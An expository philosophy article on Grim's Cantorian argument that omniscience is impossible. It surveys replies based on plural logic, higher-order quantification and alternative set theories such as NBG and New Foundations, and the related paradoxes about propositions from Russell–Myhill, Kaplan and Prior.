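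As Grim replied, a problem for all general claims is still a problem for omniscience. But the problem's generality counts against his argument. It is much more obvious that no proposition is both true and false than that every condition on truths picks out a property. If we have to give up one of these claims, the second is the better candidate, and theists can reject it for the same reason as everyone else.

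Omniscience, however, is harder to protect by narrowing the claim. Saying that there are no married bachelors loses little if it applies only to people, but someone who says that God knows every truth of some limited kind is claiming only restricted omniscience. Plantinga suggested defining omniscience instead as the greatest possible perfection in knowledge, but Grim repeated that knowledge may have no greatest degree, and Plantinga conceded that this was possible.

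Grim's position severely limits what he can assert. He can accept any instance of a law of logic, such as that "snow is white" is either true or not true, but he cannot assert the law for all propositions. He is also not entitled to a general conclusion about omniscience if that conclusion requires a claim about all propositions. Yet in his later papers he continues to write that there can be no omniscient being.

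Plantinga has to accept that we can sometimes describe exactly which truths meet a condition although no property belongs to just those truths, and he cannot say in general when this happens. Catterson sees another difficulty for theists who rely on Plantinga's reply. They traditionally hold that God chose which world to create by comparing whole worlds, and Catterson argues that to do this God must consider everything that would be true in a world as one totality, not just know each truth.

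## Can a being know all truths if they do not form one collection?

Plantinga may be right that knowing every truth does not require a set of all truths. The phrase "the truths" is plural, and a plural phrase may refer to many things without referring to one thing that contains them. If so, Grim showed only that no set of all truths exists. But this defence of omniscience relies on plural logic, which has its own version of Cantor's theorem.

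### Plural quantification

Logic students usually learn to turn plural sentences into singular ones. "There are some apples on the table" becomes "There is an apple on the table, and there is another apple on the table". This does not always work. "Some critics admire only one another" means that there are some critics, none of whom admires himself or anyone who is not one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* explains that standard logic cannot express this in the singular using only the terms "critic" and "admires".

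One could say instead that there is a set of critics whose members admire only other members. The logician George Boolos (1984) argued in *To Be is to be a Value of a Variable* that plural sentences do not need such sets. One of his examples says that there are some sets, and any set that does not belong to itself is among them. This is trivially true, because there are sets, and every set that is not a member of itself is a set. But if we translate the sentence into a claim that a single set contains every set that is not a member of itself, it becomes false, because such a set would lead to Russell's paradox.

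Boolos illustrated the same point with a bowl of Cheerios. Someone who eats the Cheerios is eating the Cheerios, not a set. A set of those Cheerios may also exist, but that does not follow from the existence of the Cheerios.

Philosophers call the use of phrases such as "there are some critics such that they ..." plural quantification. They also speak of "a plurality", which is a short way of talking about some things together and does not name a further object.

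### Absolute generality

"Everything" usually has an unstated limit. Florio (2014), in *Unrestricted Quantification*, gives the example "The student knew everything", which can be true of a student who knew all the facts relevant to the exam. An absolutely general claim has no such limit. "The empty set has no members" seems to be an example, since it rules out any member at all. "God knows every truth" must also have no limit, or it might mean only that God knows every truth relevant to some purpose.

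Florio takes two questions from Agustín Rayo and Gabriel Uzquiano, who edited *Absolute Generality* (2006). The first is whether any domain includes absolutely everything, and the second is whether anybody's words can ever range over it. If a domain has to be a set, the answer to both is no in standard set theory, because no set contains everything. Grim's first defence against Plantinga assumed that a domain is a set.

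Richard Cartwright named this assumption the All-in-One Principle and argued against it in *Speaking of Everything* (1994). According to the principle, we can speak about some things only if one set-like object has them all as members. Cartwright thought that only the things themselves need to exist. To say that every biscuit in the jar is stale, I need only the biscuits, even if there is also a set of them.

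Grim finds much the same idea in Keith Simmons's *On an Argument Against Omniscience* (1993), which quotes the logician D. A. Martin. On this view, the truths are many but do not together form a single thing. Grim's original argument shows that no single object has all of them as members, but an omniscient being only has to know each truth, which does not require such an object.

### Cantor's theorem in the plural

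The plural form of Cantor's theorem is that if there are at least two things, there are more pluralities of things than things. Spencer's *Two Mereological Arguments against the Possibility of an Omniscient Being* states the theorem in this form and uses it against omniscience. For a finite number *n* of things, there are 2ⁿ − 1 pluralities, one fewer than the number of subsets, because there is an empty set but no empty plurality. Two things, *a* and *b*, give three pluralities: *a* alone, *b* alone, and *a* and *b* together. Boolos counted more than two hundred Cheerios in his bowl, which gives over 10⁶⁰ pluralities.

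Applied to truths, the theorem yields a contradiction without any mention of sets:

1. Suppose that every plurality of truths has its own truth, which is a truth about those truths and is not the own truth of any others.
2. At least one own truth is not among the truths it is about. To see this, take any two truths *a* and *b*, and suppose that every own truth is among the truths it is about. Then the own truth of *a* alone is *a*, and the own truth of *b* alone is *b*. The own truth of *a* and *b* together must be one of the two, but each of them is already the own truth of something else.
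3. So there are some truths that are exactly the own truths that are not among the truths they are about. Call them the Ds.
4. By step 1, the Ds have their own truth, *d*.
5. If *d* is not one of the Ds, then *d* is an own truth that is not among the truths it is about, so it is one of the Ds.
6. If *d* is one of the Ds, then *d* is not among the truths it is about. But those are the Ds, so *d* is not one of the Ds.

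Both cases end in contradiction. We can avoid the contradiction in Grim's argument about sets by denying that there is a set of all truths. This argument doesn't assume such a set, so the mistake must be in step 1 or step 3. Step 3 relies on plural comprehension, the principle that if at least one thing meets a condition, then there are some things that are exactly the things that meet it.

Anyone who defends omniscience by treating truths as many things rather than one collection must either deny that every plurality of truths has a distinct truth about it or restrict plural comprehension. Florio and Linnebo (2021) describe a more general version of this choice in *The Many and the One*. We often move from many things to one, for example from some students to their group or set, or from some truths to a truth about them. But traditional plural logic, which has unrestricted comprehension,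 proves that there are more pluralities than objects, so there cannot be a different object for each plurality. Florio and Linnebo also consider the view that nobody can speak of absolutely everything, which avoids the contradiction by letting the domain grow.

### Grim's reply

In 2000 Grim answered that his argument can run "entirely in the plural". He held that any truths, such as those a particular being knows, are outnumbered by the truths about one or more of them, so the being does not know every truth.

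To resist, Grim thought, a defender would have to say that there are certain truths, exactly those that meet the diagonal condition, but that there is "no truth whatsoever" about them. He thought that this violates our basic concept of truth.

His objection works against someone who says that the Ds exist and that nothing is true of them. But step 1 requires a different truth about each plurality, not just some truth about each. A defender can deny this by saying that some pluralities share their truths, as they do on the coarse-grained view that Beall used against Grim. On that view, the truth that *a* is one of *a* and *b* and the truth that *a* is one of *a* and *c* are the same necessary truth.

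Sharing is harder to accept on a fine-grained view. Suppose we assign to any truths the truth that they are true. The reasoning in steps 3 to 6 then shows that the Ds share this truth with some other truths. So saying that the Ds are true expresses the same proposition as saying that those other truths are true. This is strange if what a proposition is about helps to determine which proposition it is, but it is less strange than some things having no truths about them.

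Spencer's second argument shows that giving up own truths may not be enough. It starts from beliefs:

- An omniscient being believes of each thing that it exists.
- So for any things there are, there are also the being's beliefs that those things exist.
- If any objects whatever make up a larger object, these beliefs make up one too.
- Different pluralities of things give different larger objects, provided that one combination of such beliefs cannot also be divided into others.
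- So there are at least as many objects as pluralities, which contradicts the plural form of Cantor's theorem.

A theist can reject the principle that any objects together make up a larger one. Many people doubt this principle on other grounds. For example, a shoe and the Eiffel Tower do not obviously make up anything. A theist can also reply that God's knowledge does not consist of a separate belief for each thing.

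### Restricting plural comprehension

Grim's objection does not work against someone who restricts plural comprehension. Grim assumes that the Ds exist and asks how there could be no truth about them. But if comprehension fails for the diagonal condition, the Ds do not exist, so there is nothing for such a truth to be about.

But plural comprehension is hard to give up. Boolos thought that "There are some trucks of which every truck is one" means only that there are some trucks and that every truck is a truck. If he was right, many instances of the principle are close to trivial. He mentioned the worry that understanding plurals does not justify comprehension for every condition, and did not answer it, but said that little of ordinary set theory would be likely to survive if it were correct. It also seems that once we agree that certain truths meet a condition, we can call them "those truths".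 Plantinga's doubt that the diagonal condition picks out a property was easier to defend, because a property is an object in addition to the truths that have it.

Florio and Linnebo nevertheless restrict plural comprehension. In their "critical" plural logic we can speak of absolutely everything, but there is no plurality of everything. One reason for the restriction is that they want to explain a set as an object constituted by its many members. Florio points out that plural comprehension and the claim that any things form a set together imply that every condition defines a set, which leads to Russell's paradox. Most philosophers who accept absolute generality keep comprehension and hold that some things do not form a set, while Linnebo keeps the claim about sets and restricts comprehension. Someone who wants every plurality of truths to have its own truth can also restrict comprehension.

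If every plurality of truths has its own truth, and if we can always select from some given things those that meet a condition, then no things are all the truths. Otherwise we could select the Ds from them and derive the contradiction. A defender of omniscience can still say, in the singular, that God knows each truth. But then, oddly, there are no such things as the truths that God knows, because they would be all the truths. We can speak of "the truths that she knows" for any ordinary person, and Grim's plural argument begins with just such a phrase. A theist who restricts comprehension has to explain why we cannot speak of God's knowledge in this way.

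### Truth as a mass

Catterson accepts that there can be many things without a whole that contains them, but he thinks theists need such a whole, because God chooses between complete worlds. He solves this by denying that truths are things we can count.

He starts with Frege's test, on which we can count what falls under a concept only if the concept marks off its instances and does not let us divide them arbitrarily into parts that are also instances. Half a llama is not a llama, so we can count llamas. Half a cup of water is still water, so "How many waters are there?" has no answer until we choose a unit, such as a cup.

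Catterson argues that "proposition" and "truth" are mass nouns, like "water". He takes a proposition to be a representation that consists neither of words nor of physical material. He infers that every part of it must also represent something, as the left half of a perfect picture of a llama represents the llama's left half. Each part is accurate or inaccurate, so it is true or false and is itself a proposition. The concept of a proposition therefore sets no unit for counting, and without a unit it makes no sense to ask whether there are more truths than some set has members. On his view, an omniscient being knows one representation rather than a huge number of truths. This representation, which he calls R, shows the whole world accurately and in full detail.

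It is hard to see how a picture could represent that there is no elephant in the room, or that it will either rain or snow. Catterson answers that a picture can be true or false even if there are things it cannot represent. But an omniscient being also has to know the truths that pictures cannot represent. He adds that a representation can resemble its object in logical form. For example, if we model propositions as sets of possible worlds, the set for "P or Q" is the union of the sets for P and Q. But this model does not help him show that propositions cannot be counted, because sets can be counted.

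The argument about the Ds also never counts truths. It only needs some truths to be distinct from others, and the two halves of a picture are distinct even if we could have divided it elsewhere. Catterson's further claim about which truths exist does block the argument. On one version of his theory, no truths exist separately from R. On another, a truth exists only if some mind has formed the representation. A block of marble could become many statues, but the statues that nobody has carved do not exist. In the same way, there could be a truth about every plurality of truths even if not every plurality has one. This gives a defender of omniscience a reason to deny that every plurality has its own truth, but only if truths depend on minds or have no separate existence.

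R represents everything that exists, so if R exists, it must also contain a complete representation of itself. An infinitely detailed picture might be able to do this, but one with only finitely many levels of detail could not.

### Quantifying into sentence position

William Alston proposed that God has no beliefs and is directly aware of facts. Catterson points out that this does not solve the problem, because for every set of facts there is the further fact that this set exists. By Cantor's theorem, there would again be too many facts to form a set. Facts, like propositions, are objects that a set can contain. A more radical option is to talk about everything God knows without treating it as made up of objects of any kind.

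Standard logic has variables that take the place of names. From "Socrates is foolish" we can infer "For some *x*, *x* is foolish". Higher-order logic also has variables that take the place of other expressions, including whole sentences. From "Socrates is foolish" we can then infer "For some *p*, *p*". Omniscience becomes:

For every *p*, if *p*, then it knows that *p*.

Replacing *p* with a sentence gives, for example, "If snow is white, then it knows that snow is white". We don't need to add "is true", and nothing in the formula refers to a proposition.

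English has no idiomatic way to say this, so philosophers often read the formula aloud as "For every proposition *p*". Goodman (2022), in *Higher-order logic as metaphysics*, argues that the word "proposition" is then only part of a way of pronouncing the formula, and shows which kind of expression the variable replaces. Similarly, someone who reads a formula as "There is an *x* such that" is not claiming that there is a special kind of thing called an *x*. Dorr (2023), in *Higher-Order Quantification and the Elimination of Abstract Objects*, agrees that we can understand these formulas without translating them into English, by learning the rules for reasoning with them, as we do with the symbols of standard logic.

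If truths are not objects, there is no set or plurality of them. But we can still give a diagonal argument using conditions instead of pluralities. A condition is expressed by a phrase that turns one sentence into another, such as "it is not the case that". Suppose every condition were paired with some *p* that is paired with no other condition. We could then define a diagonal condition, which *p* meets if it is paired with some condition it does not meet, and the contradiction would follow as before. Higher-order logic guarantees that this diagonal condition exists, so it proves the supposition false. Goodman uses an argument of this kind, which goes back to Russell, against the view that propositions have the same structure as sentences.

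Omniscience is not responsible for the contradiction, because it does not appear in the argument. We can also show that the claim of omniscience is consistent. Grim's argument needs only the claim that the being believes all truths and nothing else:

For every *p*, it believes that *p* if and only if *p*.

Replacing "it believes that" with "it is the case that" gives "For every *p*, it is the case that *p* if and only if *p*", which is a truth of logic. If a contradiction followed from the first sentence by logic alone, one would follow from the second by the same steps, and higher-order logic would be inconsistent. Refuting omniscience stated in this way therefore requires a further premise about belief or knowledge.

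A critic can object that this changes the subject, because we ordinarily say that God knows every truth, and "truth" is a noun, like "truck". Dorr argues that such English sentences are ambiguous, and that "Some proposition is true" can naturally mean the same as "For some *p*, *p*". If he is right, "God knows every truth" has a reading that the Cantorian argument does not refute. But people who believe that propositions also exist as objects can ask whether God knows all of those, and the argument about the Ds applies to those propositions.

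Florio also reports that each of the many kinds of variable in higher-order logic needs its own quantifier, so no single sentence can generalise over all the kinds. This is a serious problem for a general theory of meaning. It matters less for omniscience, because a sentence about things of any kind is still a sentence, and "for every *p*" covers every such sentence.

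## Could another set theory contain all truths?

Grim's proof that no set contains every truth uses the standard set theory, Zermelo–Fraenkel (ZF). In ZF, a condition can only select members from an existing set. There is therefore no set of all sets and, as *Consistency of Quine's New Foundations* (2014) points out, not even a set of all sets with exactly two members. Some other set theories have a collection of everything, so a defender of omniscience might look there for a collection of all truths.

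### Cantor's inconsistent multiplicities

Cantor thought that some collections were not sets. *Bolzano and the Part-Whole Principle* (2019) quotes one of the 1899 letters in which he explained this to the mathematician Richard Dedekind. For Cantor, a multiplicity is a set, or "one finished thing", if we can suppose without contradiction that all its members exist together. Otherwise, he called it inconsistent, or absolutely infinite. One of his examples was the totality of everything thinkable.

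Another was the totality of ordinal numbers, which mark positions in a series that continues past all the finite numbers. If the ordinals formed a set, some ordinal would be greater than every ordinal in the set, yet it would also have to be in the set. Tapp (2014) explains in *Absolute Infinity* that Cantor treated such contradictions as ordinary proofs that the ordinals do not form a set, not as a crisis for his theory.

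Cantor could have treated Grim's argument in the same way, as a proof that the truths form an inconsistent multiplicity. But his distinction gives no way to tell in advance which multiplicities are consistent. *Theological Reasoning of Cantor's Set Theory* (Trlifajová, 2024) discusses a letter of 28 August 1899 in which Cantor asked how he could know that his infinite sets were not inconsistent too. He answered that nobody can prove consistency even for finite multiplicities, and that we have to accept it as an axiom.

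Cantor also used the word "absolute" for God. In 1883 he wrote that the Absolute in God "permits no determination whatsoever". In a letter of 1908, he described the Absolute as lying beyond everything finite and transfinite (his word for the infinite sizes that mathematics can study) and said that many people call it God. Tapp attributes the well-known remark that Cantor's infinite numbers were steps to the throne of God to the mathematician Gerhard Kowalewski, who used it in 1950 to describe Cantor's attitude. Tapp also notes that when Cantor called God's intelligence absolute, he meant that it was free of limits and was not describing its size. Grim's problem remains, because omniscience in the usual sense still requires God to know every truth.

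Theists who want to rely on Cantor face a further difficulty, because he argued from God's knowledge to the existence of infinite sets. Bernard Bolzano, a Bohemian mathematician and philosopher, had already connected the two. According to Trlifajová, Bolzano argued that there must be at least one truth, since otherwise it would be true that there are none. There must also be a second, since if there were only one, that fact would be a further truth. He continued in this way to infinitely many truths, and held that God, being omniscient, knows them all.

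Cantor gave his own version in an 1888 letter, translated in *Cantorian Infinity and Philosophical Concepts of God* (van der Veen and Horsten, 2013). In it, God knows every finite number distinctly and all at once. Together these numbers form a single thing, which God also knows. Cantor held that to know a thing is to know it under a single form, so there must be a number that applies to all the finite numbers together, as seven applies to the notes of an octave. This is the first infinite number.

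The same reasoning seems to apply to truths. If God knows all of them at once, they should also form a single thing with a number, and so a set. Van der Veen and Horsten raise this problem for sets. Cantor could prove that the totality of sets has no number, but he did not explain why sets fail to form a definite totality in God's mind if they all exist there. A theist who takes from Cantor the idea that truths form an inconsistent multiplicity therefore has to reject or limit Cantor's argument from God's knowledge.

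### Proper classes

Cantor did not give a theory of inconsistent multiplicities, but John von Neumann, Paul Bernays and Kurt Gödel later developed one, now called NBG, in which every collection is a class. Classes that are members of other classes are sets, and the rest are proper classes. The class of all sets is a proper class. So is the class of all sets that do not belong to themselves. Because this class is not a set, it is not one of its own members, and Russell's paradox does not arise.

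Suppose we add the word "truth" to the vocabulary of NBG and let truths be members of classes. There is then a class T of all truths. If every set of truths has its own truth, meaning a truth about that set and no other, then T cannot be a set, but it can be a proper class. We can still define R, the collection from the earlier argument without counting, as the class of all own truths that do not belong to the sets they are about. R is now a proper class, so if only sets need their own truths, R does not need one, and there is no contradiction.

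However, it is hard to see why only sets should have truths about them. The truth t₁, that snow is white, either belongs to R or does not, and either way there is a truth about R. Suppose that every class of truths, including the proper classes, has its own truth. Let D be the class of all truths that are some class's own truth but do not belong to that class. The contradiction then returns, because D's own truth would belong to D exactly when it did not.

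This argument works only if D exists. The definition of D begins "for some class", so it quantifies over classes. In NBG, a condition is guaranteed to define a class only if it quantifies over members of classes, such as sets and truths, and not over classes themselves. D is therefore not guaranteed to exist in NBG. Morse–Kelley set theory is stronger and lacks this restriction, so D does exist there. In Morse–Kelley, then, there can be a class of all truths, but different classes of truths cannot always have different truths about them.

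NBG can accommodate both claims. We can suppose the only classes are those that some permitted condition describes. Each condition is a finite string of symbols, perhaps together with a few particular sets or truths, so there are enough truths to give each class a different one. D is not one of these classes, because its description mentions all classes.

As with Plantinga's restriction on properties, we can still describe exactly which truths D would contain, although there is no such class. A class of all truths may also add little. Van der Veen and Horsten mention the view that proper classes are not really entities in NBG, which only assigns a class to each condition. On this view, to say that there is a class of all truths is to say little more than that "is a truth" is a meaningful condition.

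Grim made a different objection in 1988, that a class of all truths should be a member of other classes, which a proper class cannot be. For example, it should belong to the class of classes of propositions and form a pair with the class of all falsehoods. If there is a class containing, for each being, the class of things that being knows, then the class of things God knows should be a member of it. Quine had complained more generally that we want to be able to form finite classes of any things there are, which is impossible if some of those things are proper classes.

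A theist can reply that we rarely need such further classes. We can say that God knows more than Moses by comparing what they know, without putting both bodies of knowledge into another class. But the objection makes it harder to answer Grim by adding a new kind of collection that can contain proper classes. If these collections obey the usual rules for sets, T behaves like an ordinary set among them. The diagonal class D then exists, so again not every class of truths can have its own truth.

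### New Foundations

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine proposed a different solution in 1937, a set theory called New Foundations (NF). It has a set of everything, which is a member of itself. Quine avoided Russell's paradox by restricting the form of the conditions that define sets.

To test a condition, we try to give each variable in it a whole number. In "*x* = *y*", the two variables must get the same number. In "*x* is a member of *y*", the number for *y* must be exactly one higher than the number for *x*. If we can number the whole condition in this way, it is stratified, and there is a set of all the things that meet it.

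| Condition on *x* | Numbering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = *x* | *x* gets 0 | a set of everything |
| *x* has exactly two members | the members get 0 and *x* gets 1 | a set of all two-membered sets |
| *x* is not a member of *x* | *x* would have to be one higher than itself | no guarantee of a set |

The numbers are used only in the test and do not sort objects into levels, so any set may be a member of any other.

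The subsets of a set of everything, V, are also its members, so V cannot have more subsets than members, and Cantor's theorem must fail for it. In NF, the proof fails at the step that defines the left-out set D, which contains each member *x* that does not belong to its partner f(*x*). A pairing is a set of ordered pairs, and in NF the two items in a pair must have the same number, so *x* and f(*x*) must have the same number. But the condition for D also involves whether *x* belongs to f(*x*), which requires the number of f(*x*) to be one higher. The condition is therefore not stratified, and D may not exist.

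A slightly different version of the proof does work. In it, we pair each one-member set {*x*} with a subset, instead of pairing the member *x* itself. The number for {*x*} is one higher than the number for *x*, so it matches the number for the subset. The theorem in NF is therefore that every set has more subsets than one-member subsets.

NF proves that every set has more subsets than one-member subsets. In ZF this is equivalent to Cantor's theorem, because we can pair each *x* with {*x*}. In NF the condition that defines this pairing is not stratified, and for V, the set of everything, no such pairing exists. Strangely, there are fewer one-member sets than things, although each thing has a one-member set of its own. NF can still prove that the whole numbers have more subsets than members, because another method pairs them with their one-member sets.

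Suppose that NF has a set T of all truths, and that for every subset of T there is a different truth about it. The diagonal argument requires a set of all those truths that do not belong to the subsets they are about. If a truth and its subset must get the same number, as the items in a pair do, the condition is not stratified, so NF does not guarantee that this set exists and the argument stops. This depends on how we extend NF, since Quine's axioms do not mention truths. If the subset had to get a number one higher than its truth, the condition would be stratified and the contradiction would return. A defender of omniscience therefore needs a reason to choose the first rule other than that it keeps T.

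### Mar's use of New Foundations

The philosopher Gary Mar (1993), in *Why "Cantorian" Arguments Against the Existence of God Don't Work*, used NF to argue that the version of Grim's argument with sets begs the question because it assumes a form of Cantor's theorem that some set theories do not contain. He answered the version without sets as Plantinga did, and added that Cantor's own writings provide the means to answer both versions.

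Grim replied in 2000 that his argument does not have to rely on a theorem of set theory, because each step can be stated as a claim about truths. Adopting NF then means giving up one of these claims. An unstratified condition still makes sense in NF and still applies to some things and not to others. NF only fails to provide a set of the things it applies to. Grim thought the corresponding view about truths would be the one he rejected in his plural argument, that certain things meet the diagonal condition but there is no truth about them.

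But a defender who uses NF does not have to accept this. Even if no set contains exactly certain truths, something may still be true of them, for instance that each is a truth. NF blocks the step from some truths to a set of them, so it answers the version of the argument that needs this step, but not Grim's plural argument, which never takes it. A defender could also apply the stratification test to pluralities, but this would restrict plural comprehension, which has its own drawbacks.

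Mar's charge of begging the question is also too strong if it means that Grim had no right to use Cantor's theorem. The principle behind the theorem is plausible, and the existence of a theory without it does not make it false. NF does help answer one of Grim's complaints, that Plantinga had no general principle for deciding which diagonals to reject. Stratification is such a principle, and anyone can check whether a condition satisfies it. But it concerns only the form of a condition, and it is not obvious why form should determine which collections of truths exist.

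### Mathematical induction

Grim's main complaint about NF and NBG in 1988 was that both give up general mathematical induction. Induction is the principle that if 0 meets a condition, and *n* + 1 meets it whenever *n* does, then every whole number meets it. The usual proof of this for a given condition relies on the set of numbers that meet it, so the proof is unavailable in a theory that does not provide that set. In NF this affects conditions that are not stratified, and in NBG it affects some that quantify over classes. Quine himself called the omission in NF "needless and arbitrary".

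Grim argued that adding general induction brings back his problem. Quine's later system in *Mathematical Logic* and a strengthened form of NBG both include it, but they also restore enough of Cantor's reasoning to rule out a class of all truths.

This objection is weaker than it seems. We can add induction for every condition as an axiom without adding a set for every condition. If the whole numbers of a theory are only the ordinary ones, 0, 1, 2 and so on, then induction holds for any condition, whether or not it has a corresponding set. *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent* (Holmes 2015) has a section on building models with this feature. Ordinary arithmetic is unaffected in NF, because any condition that mentions only whole numbers, addition and multiplication is stratified. Grim gave the objection less weight in 2000.

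NF has other consequences that may be harder to accept. In 1953 Ernst Specker showed that it refutes the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty, non-overlapping sets, some set contains exactly one member of each. It follows that some sets have no well-ordering, so the claim that every set has one, used earlier as an example of a truth about all sets, would be false. A theist who adopts NF therefore has to change some of the mathematics that God is supposed to know.

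### Is New Foundations consistent?

When Grim wrote in 1988, nobody knew whether NF was consistent. Ronald Jensen had shown in 1969 that a variant called NFU is consistent. NFU allows urelements, objects that have no members but are distinct from the empty set. NF rules them out because it treats any two things with the same members as identical.

NFU suits truths better for this reason. The truth that snow is white does not seem to have members, but it does not seem to be the empty set either. In NFU there can be many different truths without members, as well as a set of them all. NFU is also compatible with the axiom of choice. With that axiom, the set of everything has more members than subsets, so there are enough objects for every subset to have its own truth.

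The original theory, NF, was much harder to prove consistent. *Consistency of Quine's New Foundations* offered a proof in 2014, but it did not settle the question. Holmes's strategy goes back to 1995, when he showed that NF is consistent if a certain extension of Zermelo's set theory without the axiom of choice is consistent. His later paper constructs a model of that extension. In 2024, according to *On the consistency of NF via Fuzzy Forcing* (2025), Holmes and Sky Wilshaw formalised a proof in Lean, a program that checks every step. Their proof uses tangled type theory, in which sets come in levels and a set can have members from any lower level. NF is therefore consistent if Lean's underlying theory is consistent. Any consistency proof for a theory this strong needs a similar assumption, because Gödel showed that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

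Grim claims that omniscience is impossible in any logic we have. If part of the reason is that a collection of everything leads to contradiction, New Foundations (NF) is a counterexample. We can also use NF to show that the formal assumptions about truths are consistent. If we count every object in NF as a truth and assign each set itself as its truth, then there is a set of all truths, and each of its subsets has a different truth.

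But this interpretation does not involve truth in the ordinary sense. *A direct proof of Infinity in NF-0* (2026), which uses Lean to check a theorem about a fragment of NF, cautions that such a check establishes a theorem only for the exact definitions in the program. Holmes and Wilshaw's theorem is about sets, and does not cover a theory that adds principles about truth, belief or knowledge. A defender of omniscience would have to show that NF remains consistent when those principles are added, and give a reason to think NF's axioms are true of collections of truths.

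## How many propositions are there, and can each of them be thought?

Choosing a different set theory doesn't settle whether propositions themselves behave consistently. Some paradoxes about propositions arise even if nobody is omniscient and nobody believes in a set of all truths. Russell found one in 1902, a year after he found his paradox about sets. Two more, from the philosophers Arthur Prior and David Kaplan, concern whether someone could think, write or assert a certain proposition and nothing else.

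### The Russell–Myhill paradox

For any class of propositions, there seems to be a proposition that everything in the class is true, which we can call the class's own proposition. Some classes contain their own propositions. For example, the class of all propositions contains the false proposition that all propositions are true. Other classes, such as the empty class, do not contain their own propositions.

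Let *w* be the class of every proposition that is some class's own proposition but does not belong to that class. Let *r* be *w*'s own proposition, that everything in *w* is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox* derives a contradiction from two assumptions about when propositions are the same:

- If the proposition that everything is F is the same as the proposition that everything is G, then for any particular thing, the proposition that it is F is the same as the proposition that it is G.
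- If two "if ... then" propositions are the same, then their "if" parts are the same, and so are their "then" parts.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that *r* is in *w*. Then *r* is the own proposition of some class *m*, and *r* is not in *m*.
2. Since *r* is also *w*'s own proposition, the proposition that everything in *w* is true is the same as the proposition that everything in *m* is true.
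3. By the first assumption, we can apply both to *r* itself. The proposition that if *r* is in *w* then *r* is true is the same as the proposition that if *r* is in *m* then *r* is true.
4. By the second assumption, the proposition that *r* is in *w* is the same as the proposition that *r* is in *m*.
5. But *r* is not in *m*, so *r* is not in *w*. This contradicts step 1.
6. So *r* is not in *w*. But then *r* is the own proposition of a class that does not contain it, so *r* is in *w* after all.

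The earlier argument about the set R assumed that different sets of truths have different truths about them. Here steps 2 to 4 establish this using the two assumptions. Both assumptions come from the structured view, on which propositions have parts arranged like the parts of sentences, and two propositions are the same only if they have the same parts in the same arrangement. The structured view therefore supports Grim's premise that each collection of truths has its own truth, but it also leads to a contradiction.

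Russell had hoped to avoid such contradictions with his theory of types, which sorts things into individuals, classes of individuals, classes of those classes, and so on. A class can have members only from the type just below it, so no class can belong to itself. But Russell's theory treated every proposition as an individual, whatever it was about. So it still makes sense to ask whether *r* is in *w*, and the contradiction remains.

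Russell wrote to Frege about the problem in September 1902, and Frege blamed Russell's notation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply is probably not enough, because Frege believed in objective "thoughts", and there seems to be a different thought about every class of thoughts. John Myhill rediscovered the paradox in 1958, in a logical system that Alonzo Church had developed from Frege's ideas.

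Giving up classes doesn't avoid the contradiction. Russell tried this from 1905 to 1907 and found a version that uses properties instead. A proposition has the property W if, for some property F, it is the proposition that everything with F is true, and it does not itself have F. The proposition that everything with W is true then has W exactly when it does not.

The paradox does not depend on false propositions either. Menzel (2023), in *Pure Logic and Higher-order Metaphysics*, derives it by assigning to each set *x* the proposition that *x* is identical to *x*. These propositions are all true, so the paradox arises for truths as well as for propositions in general.

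### Kaplan's paradox

The coarse-grained view avoids the Russell–Myhill paradox because it allows different classes to share a proposition. But it leads to another problem, which Kaplan published in 1995. On this view, we can treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Kaplan considered the claim that for each proposition, there could be a situation in which it is the only one with some property, such as being what a certain person is thinking at a certain time. The claim looks as harmless as saying that each runner in a race could be the only winner.

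If propositions are sets of possible worlds and there are only three worlds, there are eight propositions. In each world, at most one proposition can be the only one a particular person is thinking at a given time. So at most three of the eight propositions can be the only one that person is thinking at that time. Adding worlds does not help, because by Cantor's theorem there are always more sets of worlds than worlds.

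We can also identify a proposition that is left out. Suppose that the person's thoughts are these:

| World | Her only thought there | Is it true there? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the proposition true in worlds 1 and 2 | yes |
| 2 | the proposition true in world 3 only | no |
| 3 | the proposition true in no world | no |

The diagonal proposition is true in worlds 2 and 3 and false in world 1, so it is the proposition that what she is thinking is false. It is not her only thought in any world. If we changed her thoughts, the diagonal proposition would change too, and it would still never be her only thought.

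Kaplan blamed the view that propositions are sets of worlds. But Uzquiano (2018), in *Cantorian Counterexamples and the Limits of Thought*, points out that we can refute Kaplan's claim in a simple system of logic, without comparing the sizes of any collections. He suggests using the sets that Cantor's proof leaves out as a guide to more informative results of this kind. In the example above, the left-out proposition is about the falsity of the person's own thoughts. Prior proved a theorem about such propositions in 1961.

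### Prior's theorem

Suppose that a machine records at noon that everything it records at noon is false. Call this proposition L.

1. If L were true, everything the machine records at noon would be false. Since the machine records L at noon, L would be false. So L is not true.
2. Since L is false, not everything the machine records at noon is false. So it records something true at noon.
3. This true record is not L, because L is false. So the machine records at least two things at noon, one true and one false.

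Yet the machine may have printed only one line. We seem to have deduced from logic alone that a second record exists. Church had noticed the same problem with the ancient story of Epimenides, a Cretan who asserts that nothing a Cretan asserts is true. If he asserts this, some Cretan must have asserted something true, even if nobody else in Crete has ever spoken.

In the notation for quantifying into sentence position, with Q for any phrase such as "the machine records at noon that", Prior's theorem is:

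Q∀p(Qp → ¬p) → (∃p(Qp ∧ p) ∧ ∃p(Qp ∧ ¬p)).

The proof uses only ordinary propositional logic and universal instantiation, the rule that what holds for everything holds in each case. Step 1 uses this rule to apply "everything the machine records at noon is false" to L.

Prior replied that the printed line fails to express any proposition, so the machine has recorded nothing. Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano (2016) object in *Higher-Order Free Logic and the Prior-Kaplan Paradox* that the theorem also applies to what the machine seems to record. Suppose the machine seems to record that everything it seems to record at noon is false. Prior would then have to deny that the machine even seems to record this. Other philosophers hold that the line expresses several propositions, or a different one from the one it appears to express, but they then need to explain which. Field rejects all of these replies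 in *Propositions, Properties, and Paradox* because he thinks the basic paradoxes concern propositions themselves, not how sentences express them.

The theorem implies only that nobody can think that all their thoughts are false without also thinking something true, so none of this shows that L is unthinkable. The theorem is not a problem for an omniscient being, which has a great many true beliefs and never believes that all its beliefs are false, because that belief would be false. Bacon and colleagues note that Kaplan's claim is not even initially plausible if we replace thinking with knowing.

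### Allowing propositions to be shared

The most direct reply to the Russell–Myhill paradox is to reject the structured view, as Goodman does. Some different classes then have the same proposition, so the step from *w* to *m* fails. Beall's reply to Grim takes the most extreme form of this position, which implies that a child who knows that 7 + 5 = 12 knows all of mathematics.

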